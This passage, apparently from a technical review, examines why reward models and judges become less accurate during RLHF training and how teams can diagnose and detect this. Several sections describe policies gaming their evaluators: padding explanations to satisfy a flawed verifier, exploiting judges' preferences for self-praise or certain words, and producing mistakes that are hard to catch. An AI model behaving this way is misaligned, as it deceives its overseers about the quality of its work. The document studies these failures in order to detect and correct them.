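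Nie and colleagues do not say whether the diagonal cells include training pairs. If they do, part of the drop comes from memorisation. The experiment with three annotators gives some reason to suspect this, because its reward models matched only about 60% of single labels, which is close to the static accuracy on later batches and well below the 72 to 74% on the diagonal. The diagonal may also be higher because the matrix used clearer pairs or more careful labels. Until this is settled, the 50 to 62% on later batches is a more reliable finding than the size of the drop.

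### Why unfamiliar outputs can raise the error

If unfamiliar outputs do cause a decline, part of the reason is that the preference data contains few examples of them. Suppose a reward model misranks 45% of pairs of long replies full of citations and 20% of all other pairs. If the citation-filled pairs make up 1% of its training data, its error rate on a test set with the same mixture is 0.01 × 45% + 0.99 × 20% = 20.25%. If policy training then raises their share to 20% of current pairs, the error rate on current pairs reaches 25%, while the error rate on the old test set is still 20.25%. Measuring the error rate on the citation-filled pairs separately would be unreliable, because an old test set of 1,000 pairs contains only about ten of them.

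Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, prove a limit on how much such a shift can matter. Let $\hat r$ be the reward model's score, $r^*$ the true reward, $p_{\text{train}}$ the distribution of prompts and replies behind the preference data, and $p_{\text{now}}$ the current one. Then

$$\left|\mathbb{E}_{\text{now}}[\hat r - r^*]\right| \le C\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[(\hat r - r^*)^2]}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\left(\frac{p_{\text{now}}}{p_{\text{train}}}\right)^2\right]}.$$

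The average error on current outputs is at most the root-mean-square error on the training distribution times a coverage factor $C$. This factor is 1 if the distribution has not shifted and grows when the policy often produces outputs that were rare in the preference data. The proof requires rewards between 0 and 1, a finite coverage factor, and a policy that never produces outputs with zero probability under the training distribution. Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of a factor for changed prompts and a factor for the changed policy, so the two kinds of shift can compound.

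The bound is on scores, but the same inequality holds for the share of misranked pairs. In the example, $C$ is about 2.16 and the square root of 20.25% is 45%, so the error on current pairs can be at most 97%, while the actual error is 25%. The bound contains the right quantities to track, but it is far too loose to estimate the error. The original bound on scores is also hard to apply, because its training error depends on the true rewards, which preference labels don't reveal.

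Unfamiliar outputs don't necessarily raise a reward model's error rate. If the model also misranked 20% of the citation-filled pairs, their growing share would not change its overall error rate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a run in which a judge stayed reliable while the policy's answers changed. The paper compares the judge's reward with an answer key for all 25,600 answers that the policy wrote during training. The gap between average reward and true accuracy stayed flat, and the reward never exceeded the accuracy. Human preferences have no answer key, so a similar check on a reward model would need new labels throughout training.

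### Retraining with new preferences

Collecting comparisons on the latest policy's outputs adds those outputs to the reward model's training data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds, again with a gold reward model in place of people. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model compared its answers, and a new reward model was used to train the next policy.

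Overoptimisation shrank each round, but every version of the method still had a little after the fourth. For most versions, the gains slowed after three rounds. Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than using only those from the latest round. Meta also trains its reward models on all earlier data, and the cells below the diagonal show that they stay accurate on old batches.

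Starting each round's policy from the original model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation, so training with a better reward model doesn't necessarily correct behaviour learned from a worse one. These experiments used small models, with 410 million parameters in the policy and at most 160 million in the reward models.

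### Reweighting old preferences

Ackermann and colleagues tried to adapt the reward model without collecting any new labels. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, reuses the original comparisons but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write:

1. Train a reward model on the original comparisons, and train the policy on its scores for 100,000 samples.
2. For each original pair, calculate how much more or less likely the current policy is to write each reply than the starting policy was. Multiply the two ratios to get the pair's weight.
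3. Train a new reward model on the weighted pairs.
4. Continue training the policy with the new reward model, and penalise it for moving away from its current state instead of its original one.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

If both replies in a pair have become twice as likely, the pair gets a weight of 4. With unlimited data, these weights give the best reward model of its type for the current policy. With limited data, a few heavily weighted pairs can dominate. In the example with citation-filled replies, full weighting would reduce 10,000 comparisons to the equivalent of about 2,150, because the effective number of comparisons is the original number divided by $C^2$.

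The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot replies. A gold reward model with 8 billion parameters labelled the training pairs and compared the final outputs with reference replies. The table shows how often the policy's output won under ordinary reinforcement learning and under the method with three successive reward models.

| Policy and task | Ordinary training | Reweighted reward models |
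|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summaries | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs, which varied by two to three points, while each of the other rows comes from a single run. The win rate also rose substantially, from 57.0% to 70.4%, when GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and the final verdicts. Retraining the reward model twice increased the running time by about a fifth, from 549 to 653 minutes.

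It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a separate run with Pythia 1B, ordinary training won 59.6% of comparisons and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the penalty's reference point while keeping the first reward model won 67.5%, which is about two thirds of the gain without any correction of the reward model.

The weights in the language-model experiments were also nearly equal. To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues used a form of the ratio that can't exceed 10 and raised it to the power of 0.001, so no pair's weight could be more than 0.23% above normal. Pairs that had become less likely could lose somewhat more weight, but a pair with 200 tokens, each 20% less likely than before, would still keep about 96% of its weight.

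The comparison lacks a reward model retrained on the same pairs with equal weights. A newly trained reward model has somewhat different flaws, so switching to it partway through could stop the policy from exploiting the original model's flaws, even without reweighting. The language-model experiments also report win rates, not the reward model's accuracy on current outputs. Testing the original, equally weighted and reweighted reward models on new pairs from the current policy would add a column to the accuracy matrix and show whether the weights made the reward model more accurate.

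## Finding out why an evaluator's accuracy fell

When an evaluator's accuracy falls, the team needs to know why before it can choose a remedy. Longer breaks may help tired annotators, but they won't stop a policy from exploiting a reward model. Accuracy can fall for four main reasons, and several can apply in the same run.

| Cause | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Harder prompts | Developers add competition problems once the policy has mastered school mathematics | The same prompts at every checkpoint, split by difficulty |
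| A more able policy | The policy stops making arithmetic slips, so its remaining mistakes are subtler | A comparison policy trained on true correctness to the same success rate |
| Training that favours errors this evaluator accepts | The policy learns to touch on many topics because a rubric judge gives credit for loose matches | A second evaluator that never supplied reward |
| A change in the evaluator | Annotators tire, new staff arrive, or a provider updates a commercial judge | Early outputs judged again in the current session |

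### How difficulty and ability affect a judge

Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence on the effects of harder prompts and a more capable policy, because they varied the two separately. They used 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o. Each model attempted 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks (2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge, and 901 in logical and scientific reasoning). Each then judged every model's solutions, including its own, without an answer key. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the 15 models' average success rate.

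Harder problems mainly made the judges reject correct solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that the judges rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest. The share of wrong solutions that the judges caught showed no clear trend with difficulty.

The wrong rejections often happened because the judge solved the problem itself and compared answers. In one problem, two people exchange coloured balls, and the task is to find the probability that their bags end up with the same contents. The solution correctly gave 1/3, but GPT-4o worked out 1/5 and rejected it. On hard problems, GPT-4o made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of its wrong rejections.

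On multiple-choice questions, this way of judging can be worse than guessing. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It then rejects every correct solution. If wrong solutions are evenly split between the two wrong options, it also accepts half of them, so its balanced accuracy is 25%.

Stronger solvers mainly made wrong solutions harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, so its FPR rose from 32% to 83%. The comparison used only problems on which every model had made at least one mistake, with one wrong solution per model for each problem, so differences between problems don't explain the rise.

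Gupta and Joshi cite the fall from 0.68 to 0.17 as the result for "a reference-free verifier". The figures match the original, but they describe one judge, one subject and two solvers. The judge and the stronger solver are both Qwen models, so shared weaknesses may have widened the gap. The general pattern is better supported because it appeared in all three subjects and for nearly every judge. It also held with a 235-billion-parameter judge, two other grading prompts, and two judges that reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Unlike the others, those two also caught more errors on easier problems.

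The stronger solvers' mistakes were harder to catch partly because they were less obvious. In GPT-4.1-mini's analysis of 98,782 wrong solutions, those from stronger solvers had fewer contradictions, basic errors and missing answers. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, contradicted itself when calculating the probability that two primes chosen from the first six have an even sum. It noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but later counted that case as even and arrived at a probability of 100%, a mistake the judge caught. Stronger solvers more often made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

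These results all compare different finished models, not checkpoints of one training run. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B differ in size, developer, training data and style. Finished models have usually also been trained on some evaluator's verdicts, so the subtlety of their mistakes may not come from ability alone. The study shows that greater ability could plausibly raise an evaluator's FPR a great deal during training, but it doesn't measure the size of this effect in any particular run.

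### Fixed prompts, split by difficulty

Using the same prompts at every checkpoint rules out the simplest form of the first cause, in which developers add harder prompts during the run. But the FPR covers only wrong outputs, and a growing share of these come from the harder prompts as the policy learns to solve the easy ones. The team should therefore sort the prompts into difficulty bands before training and calculate the FPR within each band.

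Suppose that throughout training, a judge accepts 20% of wrong outputs on easier prompts and 50% on harder ones. At the start, 60% of wrong outputs come from easier prompts, so the overall FPR is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%. By the end, only 20% come from easier prompts, so the FPR is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 50% = 44%. Weighting the final rates by the starting mix still gives an FPR of 32%, so the shift in wrong outputs toward harder prompts explains the whole rise.

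The difficulty bands must not depend on how well the current policy does, or prompts would move between them during training. A simple option is to base them on the starting policy's success rate. Without an answer key, the team can draw eight answers from a small model and treat a problem as harder the more those answers differ. Zhou and colleagues tested this measure, and their findings on difficulty were similar.

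### A comparison policy of equal ability

To measure the effect of greater ability, the team can train a comparison policy from the same starting model, with the same algorithm and prompts, but reward it only for true correctness. The team then picks the checkpoint where this policy's success rate matches that of the policy under study, ideally within each difficulty band. The two policies' remaining mistakes should be about equally subtle, but training never rewarded the comparison policy for convincing this evaluator.

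Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of comparison in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. A model with 4 billion parameters had to name the features, such as the user's role, that explained why a set of access rules allowed or blocked an action. A program could compute exactly which features were relevant, so the model's explanations could be scored exactly. The researchers trained one policy on this exact score and others on flawed versions of it, all for 150 steps from the same starting point.

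One flawed version of the evaluator checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision, so it didn't penalize extra ones. The policy trained on it learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. By the end of training, its score from the flawed evaluator was 0.94, but its true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. The policy trained on the exact score reached 0.87 and named fewer features than at the start, so the padding came from the flawed reward and not from reinforcement learning in general. In all ten replication runs, training on the flawed reward led to a lower true score than training on the exact reward. The gap varied in size and exceeded two standard errors in seven of the runs.

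Arunkumar and colleagues compared the policies after equal numbers of steps, which answers a different question from comparing them at equal success rates. Another flawed evaluator checked only whether the model gave the right decision, which it almost always did. Every explanation therefore earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps taught the policy nothing. That policy finished at 0.71, about 0.16 below the policy trained with the exact reward, but it had failed to learn rather than exploited the evaluator's flaw. A comparison at equal success rates would match it with a policy that had learned equally little.

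In some runs, the starting model is the right match. The padding policy ended with a lower true score than it began with, so greater ability can't explain its behaviour. The same applies to Wen and colleagues' policies after RLHF, whose accuracy hardly changed. Their comparison policies did become more accurate, so they did not match the RLHF policies.

Policies with the same success rate can still differ in how subtle their mistakes are. OpenAI's study of grade-school mathematics found that training on correct answers alone made solutions harder to judge. The comparison therefore counts any style changes that come with training for correctness as effects of greater ability.

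### A second evaluator

A comparison policy requires another training run and a reward for true correctness. Adding a second evaluator takes less work. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of evaluators for robot policies, recommends scoring a policy's attempts with both the training evaluator and a panel that the policy never trained against. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with their reference panel.

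For this purpose, the second evaluator should start with a similar FPR but doesn't have to be stronger. The team should score both evaluators against the same reference labels. If only the training evaluator's FPR rises, the policy has probably learned to exploit it. If both rise, the mistakes may have become subtler in general, or the policy may have found a weakness both evaluators share, as happened with the gold judge that accepted invented platform rules. The difference between the two rises is therefore a cautious estimate of exploitation. Shared weaknesses are less likely if the second evaluator comes from another developer, or if the team uses people where the first evaluator is a model.

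### Early outputs judged again

Having the evaluator judge early outputs again alongside new ones shows whether the evaluator has changed. Educational testing has long used this control, called trend scoring. NAEP, the US national assessment of school pupils, uses responses from previous years to qualify new scorers and check that scoring stays consistent.

The way the team selects outputs to repeat can make a stable evaluator seem to have changed. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) showed in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that the usual statistics can be misleading when the rescored sample does not reflect the original mix of scores. Suppose an evaluator accepts 30% of wrong outputs. When it judges them again, it accepts 80% of those it accepted before and 8.6% of those it rejected. Its FPR is still 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 8.6% = 30%. But if the team repeats equal numbers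 from each group, acceptance falls from 50% to 44%, and the evaluator seems to have become stricter. Weighting the two groups by their original shares gives the correct 30%. Donoghue and Sgammato, in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, describe both balanced and proportional samples as common designs.

The repeated outputs should span the whole session, because people's accuracy can change within an hour or two. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined workers who each labelled 200 images in a row. One worker's accuracy rose at first, was nearly perfect for most of the session, then fell in the second half and partly recovered. Repeating early outputs only at the start of the session would have missed the decline.

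Changes over weeks can be larger. In Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues' *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, in seven batches. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The students disagreed no more on longer tweets, and two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests fatigue. But each batch contained different tweets, and lower agreement doesn't show whose labels were wrong. Repeating some of the first batch in the last would have directly tested whether the students' labelling had changed.

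A few repeated items are not enough, however. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate AI-generated research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Between rounds, the team tuned the system that selected the ideas, and the average rating rose by 0.29 points out of 10. But each researcher also rated one unchanged idea in both rounds, and its rating rose by 0.44. Subtracting each researcher's change on that idea left a difference of −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45.

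Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement disappeared. A more cautious reading is that the study is inconclusive, because the interval also includes the original gain of 0.29 and the rise for the unchanged idea was not statistically significant. With only one repeated idea per person, the correction removed a possible bias but added a lot of noise.

The team can give model judges many more repeated outputs. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) used 200 items with fixed human labels and had the current judge score one of them after every five new items. Because the items and labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can shift the gap between its scores and the labels. Li simulated a silent update by replacing one Gemini model with another partway through. The method detected the change in all 60 streams of chatbot replies and 50 of 60 streams of summaries, usually after about 500 items.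 With only 50 labeled items, and one scored after every 20 new items, it detected the change in just 4 of 60 streams of each kind.

That update made the judge more lenient, so nobody could have mistaken it for a decline in the product. A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it lowers scores, just as worse outputs would. At its most cautious setting, Li's method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 streams of chatbot replies and all 120 streams of summaries. If the judge and the product change together, though, the method is designed to report only the judge's change, not how much of the decline came from each.

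### Splitting a rise of 20 points

Suppose an evaluator's FPR rises from 30% to 50% on a fixed set of prompts, and the mix of difficulty among the wrong outputs stays the same. The team has saved early outputs and trained a comparison policy. In the current session, the evaluator judges wrong outputs from three sources in random order.

| Source of the wrong outputs | When the evaluator judged them | FPR |
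|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | Original session | 30% |
| Early checkpoint | Current session | 34% |
| Comparison policy with the final policy's success rate | Current session | 38% |
| Final checkpoint | Current session | 50% |

Each row differs from the one above in a single respect, so the rise divides into three parts:

$$50-30 = \underbrace{(34-30)}_{\text{evaluator drift: }4} + \underbrace{(38-34)}_{\text{greater ability: }4} + \underbrace{(50-38)}_{\text{training against this evaluator: }12}.$$

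The arithmetic always works, but attributing each part of the change to a cause depends on assumptions. The main one is that the effects are additive, meaning that the evaluator's drift raises the FPR by 4 points on both early and late outputs. The comparison policy's mistakes must also be as subtle as the final policy's would have been without the evaluator's influence. The reference labels must be equally accurate for all three sources, and evaluators must not remember any questions from the earlier session.

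If the old version of a model judge is still available, the team can test whether the effects of the judge update and the policy change are additive. Suppose the old version accepts 42% of the final checkpoint's wrong outputs. In that case, the update raised the FPR by 8 points on late outputs but by 4 on early ones, so the effects are not additive. The policy change accounts for 12 points of the rise when measured with the old judge and 16 when measured with the new one. Neither figure is more correct, so the team should report the range.

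Updating a judge can change its scores differently on different outputs. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of several judges score the same research proposals. Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but 0.43 more lenient on strong ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on a small set of chosen proposals and by 0.73 on a wider set, although each figure is relative to the spread of scores in its own sample. If a policy improves during training, an update's effect on its early outputs can therefore be a poor estimate of the effect on its late ones.

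The estimates are also imprecise. With 162 independent wrong outputs in each row, enough to detect a rise from 30% to 45%, the margin of error is about 10 points for each of the two 4-point effects and about 11 points for the 12-point effect. Only the 12-point effect is distinguishable from zero, and barely. Drift can be estimated more precisely because the evaluator judges the same outputs twice. If 7% of its verdicts change to acceptance and 3% to rejection, the margin is about 5 points. Reducing the margin for greater ability to 4 points would take more than 1,000 wrong outputs per row.

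A second evaluator can show how much of the 12-point rise in FPR is specific to the training evaluator. If, for example, the second evaluator accepts 35% of the comparison policy's wrong outputs and 37% of the final policy's, most of what the policy learned about getting wrong outputs accepted works only on the training evaluator. If the second evaluator's FPR also rises by 12 points, the policy has found mistakes that both evaluators accept, and switching to the second would not solve the problem.

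### Remedies for each cause

If accuracy fell because of **harder prompts**, the evaluator mostly needs help recognizing correct outputs. A judge that rejects correct solutions because it can't solve the problem may do better with a reference answer, and a person may need more time. If the FPR within each difficulty band is stable, the team has no reason to change the reward. It should also stop quoting an accuracy measured on easier prompts.

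If accuracy fell because the policy became more able, the evaluator needs more time, better tools or more expertise. People could, for example, run more tests on a program or look up each quotation in its source. An automatic judge can be replaced with a stronger one, though results from Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may not be enough. On mathematics problems of medium difficulty, judges' accuracy rose almost in line with their own problem-solving ability, but on hard problems it levelled off at about 65%. When the solver was strong, discarding the solutions that a judge rejected raised the share of correct ones by at most about 10 percentage points, whether the judge was GPT-4o or a model with 7 billion parameters.

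**Training against this evaluator.** Giving human evaluators more time won't remove the policy's incentive to exploit them during training. The team can retrain the evaluator on the mistakes it accepted or, for a reward model, on new comparisons that cover the outputs missing from its original data. The team then has to test the retrained evaluator on fresh outputs. If the fault lies in the rubric or in what the reward measures, the reward has to change. In the access-rule experiment, penalising irrelevant features would stop padding from raising the reward. The team may also need to restart the policy from an earlier checkpoint, because a better reward doesn't always undo what the policy has learned.

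If accuracy fell because the human evaluators changed, they may need shorter sessions or renewed training. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* describes a common practice of mixing expert-scored responses into the normal work, then retraining scorers who do badly or having their work scored again. If the same people supply preference data, the policy may also be affected. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a rater's state persist through the reward model into the policy.

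For a model judge, the simplest remedy is to keep using the old version. If that is impossible, Zhang and Yang recommend a response that depends on how the new judge differs. If it is uniformly stricter or more lenient, the team can convert its scores to the old scale. If it ranks outputs differently, no conversion can restore the old order, so the team has to score the old outputs again. If it no longer distinguishes good outputs from bad ones, the team should not use it. Mistral-Small 3.2 failed in this way, giving 93% of 300 proposals the same score even though it wrote specific comments on each.

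### When the causes cannot be separated

Many open-ended tasks have no correctness reward, so the team can't train a comparison policy. A second evaluator then gives only the cautious estimate, and the team can't separate the effect of the policy's greater ability from the effect of the policy exploiting weaknesses that both evaluators share.

Even with a comparison policy, those two causes can be hard to separate. An evaluator that catches obvious mistakes more often than subtle ones will shift the policy towards subtle ones, as in the earlier example where selection alone raised the FPR from 20% to 55%. Training on true correctness may produce a similar shift if obvious mistakes are easier to unlearn. If both policies end up with the same subtle mistakes, the decomposition attributes the whole rise in FPR to greater ability, even though the evaluator's weakness on subtle mistakes helped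 cause it.

The policy can also affect the evaluator's accuracy. If the policy's answers grow longer, people may tire sooner and judge everything in the session less carefully, including the repeated early outputs. This would appear as evaluator drift in the decomposition, but rest or retraining would help only until the next batch of long answers. A separate group that judges only early outputs in the same week would reveal the problem, because its accuracy should hold steady while the accuracy of the group judging both early and later outputs falls.

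In other cases, the team can't determine the cause because it didn't keep the right records. If a provider updates its judge on the day the team starts a new training stage, and the team has kept neither the old judge nor any early outputs, it can't measure later how much of the decline came from each change. Storing a few hundred outputs from the first checkpoint, with their verdicts and reference labels, takes almost no space and lets the team run a proper test later.

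## Detecting falling accuracy without reference labels, and deciding when to stop

A team needs reference labels for the policy's current outputs to tell the causes of a decline apart, but often nobody can supply them. Specialists may need weeks to check a proof, and the quality of business advice may show only years later. The team can still look for signs that its evaluator has become less accurate. Each sign misses some failures, so the team should combine several and decide before training begins what would make it stop training.

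### Disagreement between evaluators

When two evaluators give opposite verdicts on an output, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the outputs, their average error rate is at least $d/2$. For example, two evaluators that disagree on 20% of outputs have an average error rate of at least 10%. This minimum rises as disagreement rises.

Judges also make more mistakes on outputs they disagree about. For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had people label 1,000 reasoning-problem answers on which five strong judges had split three to two. GPT-4o, which was not among the five, judged 93% of ordinary answers correctly but only 73% of the disputed ones. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 96% and 88%. Of the disputed answers, 71% were wrong, which Yan and colleagues attribute to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers. A team that can label only a few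 outputs will find many false positives by starting with the disputed ones.

More disagreement between evaluators doesn't show which one has become less accurate. If the policy starts to write longer proofs, a weak second judge may fail to follow them while the training judge stays accurate.

### Planted errors

A team can also create wrong outputs by taking a correct solution to a problem with a known answer, changing one step so that the result is wrong, and mixing the altered solution into the evaluator's normal work. To grade the errors by difficulty, the team can have a group of people judge the altered solutions before training and record how many of them catch each error.

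Repeating the same planted errors throughout training shows whether the evaluator has changed. Planting the same kind of error in the policy's latest solutions shows whether those solutions have become harder to check. If people catch a wrong multiplication in 80% of early solutions but only 55% of late ones, ordinary mistakes are harder to spot in the late solutions.

Planting known errors in outputs lets us estimate how many real errors evaluators miss, as software engineers have long done with bugs. If evaluators catch 60% of the planted errors and also find 30 real ones, the outputs contain about 30 / 0.6 = 50 real errors, of which 20 went unnoticed. This assumes real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. They are probably harder to catch after training against the evaluator, because training makes the errors it catches rarer. The estimate of 20 is therefore probably too low.

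Planting many errors can change how people judge. Caruso and colleagues found that people searching images need less evidence to report a target when targets are common, so a reviewer who sees a planted error in every fifth output may become stricter about all outputs. The effect should be small if only 3% of outputs contain planted errors, but planting 100 errors then requires more than 3,000 outputs. A model judge that sees each output separately doesn't have this problem.

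### Slower verdicts on a sample

A second, slower review of some outputs can reveal mistakes people made under time pressure. The team draws a random sample of outputs that people accepted within the usual time limit, adds some that they rejected, and has other people examine them for as long as they need without seeing the first verdicts. If the slower evaluators reject 12 of 100 accepted outputs, about 12% of accepted outputs contain an error that more time reveals, with an interval from 7% to 20%. Detecting a rise in this share from 5% to 12% takes about 250 slow verdicts on accepted outputs per checkpoint.

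Wen and colleagues' reading task suggests that the method could work. Readers without a time limit had determined the correct answers, while evaluators with three minutes accepted 65 to 70% of the wrong answers after RLHF. But the untimed readers answered the questions themselves and never saw the policy's persuasive arguments. Neither this experiment nor OpenAI's study of grade-school mathematics had a slower group judge the same outputs. Slower verdicts also miss any errors that people still overlook after an hour.

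For a model judge, the equivalent is longer reasoning. Its benefit is limited, since the judges that reasoned at length in Zhou and colleagues' experiments still caught fewer of the stronger solvers' mistakes.

### Confidence and response time

Confidence ratings and response times take almost no effort to collect. Falling confidence or slower verdicts suggest that outputs have become harder to judge. In OpenAI's study, correct verdicts took longer as human accuracy fell.

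Evaluation time and evaluator confidence would have given little warning of falling accuracy in Wen and colleagues' programming task. Students spent barely longer on programs from the trained model and became more confident, even though their false positive rate (FPR) rose sharply. A policy that learns to write convincing mistakes may well make its evaluators faster and more confident. Time limits and pay schemes can distort both measures further.

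### Rising approval without better test results

If the evaluator accepts more outputs while scores on an independent test stay flat, its error rates have probably changed. The share of outputs it accepts is

$$A = c\,(1-\mathrm{FNR}) + (1-c)\,\mathrm{FPR},$$

where $c$ is the share of correct outputs and FNR is the false negative rate. Suppose $c$ stays at 50% and $A$ rises from 55% to 65%. If the FNR was 10% at the start, eliminating every wrong rejection would raise $A$ by only 5 points. The FPR must therefore have risen by at least 10 points.

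The weak point is the assumption that the test measures $c$. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a known bias to judges and trained policies with them. The table shows test scores for the policies that exploited the bias.

| Policy | Instruction following (IFBench) | Health conversations (HealthBench) |
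|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without the added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Exploited a preference for certain words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Exploited a preference for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Exploited a preference for a format | 27.3 | – |
| Exploited a preference for a warm tone | – | 43.2 |

All three policies trained on instructions fell below their starting scores, so the test would have triggered an alarm. But two of the three health policies still scored slightly above their starting scores. Without the unbiased run for comparison, a team would have seen a small gain and probably continued training.

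A test that relies on a model judge can fail to reveal falling evaluator accuracy. On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy trained on instructions scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 before training and 8.5 for the policy trained without the bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that the test's judge gave higher scores for some of the same habits.

### Extrapolating from easier prompts

Teams often have reference labels for easier prompts but not for the hardest ones. Suppose a judge is right on 96%, 93% and 90% of outputs in three labelled bands of increasing difficulty. Extending the trend gives an estimate of 87% for the next band, which nobody can label. Before relying on this estimate, the team should use the easier labelled bands to predict the judge's accuracy on the hardest labelled one, then compare the prediction with the measured accuracy.

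Zhou and colleagues' results on wrong rejections suggest that the trend can change sharply once a judge can no longer solve the problems itself. A judge has probably passed that point if its own repeated attempts at a problem give scattered answers. Difficulty had no clear effect on how many wrong solutions the judges in that study caught, so extrapolation is better suited to wrong rejections than to wrong acceptances.

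Reward models have a similar weakness. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude from a survey that many become less reliable when the questions change in difficulty or subject, or when the reasoning changes format.

### The self-internalization gap

Mahmoud and colleagues found a sign of trouble that needs no second evaluator, only the policy's own probabilities. A policy usually writes a better answer when the rubric is in its prompt. The self-internalization gap measures how much less probable those rubric-guided answers become when the rubric is taken away. At each checkpoint, the researchers did the following:

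1. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and drew 10 answers to each of 300 questions.
2. They calculated the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to each answer with the rubric in the prompt.
3. They repeated the calculation for the same answers without the rubric, and subtracted.

With $\ell_t$ as the average log-probability per token at step $t$, $x_i$ as a question, $C_i$ as its rubric and $o_{ij}$ as a rubric-guided answer, the gap is

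$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{300 \times 10}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\Big[\ell_t(o_{ij}\mid x_i) - \ell_t(o_{ij}\mid x_i, C_i)\Big].$$

The gap is normally negative. If the average log-probability is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3, and each token is typically about 74% as probable without the rubric. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has come to write, without being shown the rubric, the kind of answer it writes when it is shown the rubric.

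This is useful only if the rubric-guided answers stay good. The researchers checked this in the two runs with a weak judge. In medicine, the reference panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while it always scored the policy's ordinary answers below 0.4.

In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Both curves rise early in any run that goes well, which raises the correlation, so the turning points are better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, whereas the training judge's reward peaked at or just before the end. In the medical run with the weak judge, both the gap and the panel's reward peaked at step 250. The checkpoint from that step scored almost as well on HealthBench as the best one, and better than the last.

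Longer answers don't seem to explain the result, because answers lengthened most under the weak judges, where the gap stopped closing. Repeats with larger policies gave similar peaks. The peak matched the panel's exactly for the 14-billion-parameter policy and came 75 steps before it for the 32-billion-parameter one.

These six runs cover two subjects, all with Qwen2.5 policies and one run per setup. The gap also shows only that the policy has stopped improving by the rubric's standard, which can happen while the judge's accuracy stays the same. A faulty rubric makes the gap misleading. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing to the end, even though the panel mostly preferred the untrained policy's answers when judging without the rubric.

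### An agent that searches training outputs

Wang and colleagues' biased judges come from a testbed, published in June 2026, for studying when exploitation begins and whether it can be detected. The reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a particular feature, such as self-praise. Because the researchers recorded the two parts separately, they could see when the policy began collecting the bonus. They dated the start of exploitation to the step where the average bonus and the share of top-scoring outputs with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

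They trained Qwen3-4B in eight runs, with four biases on each of two tasks. The policy exploited the bias in six runs, and an auditing agent then searched their outputs. The agent could see the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early and late outputs, guessed what had changed, measured how common that feature was at different steps, and narrowed down when it began to spread. For comparison, a simpler monitor judged three examples, including the policy's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

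| Task and bias | Exploitation began | Agent's estimate | Simple monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, certain words | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 332 |
| Health, warm tone | 68 | 75 | No alert |
| Health, certain words | 91 | 86 | No alert |
| Health, self-praise | 460 | 454 | No alert |

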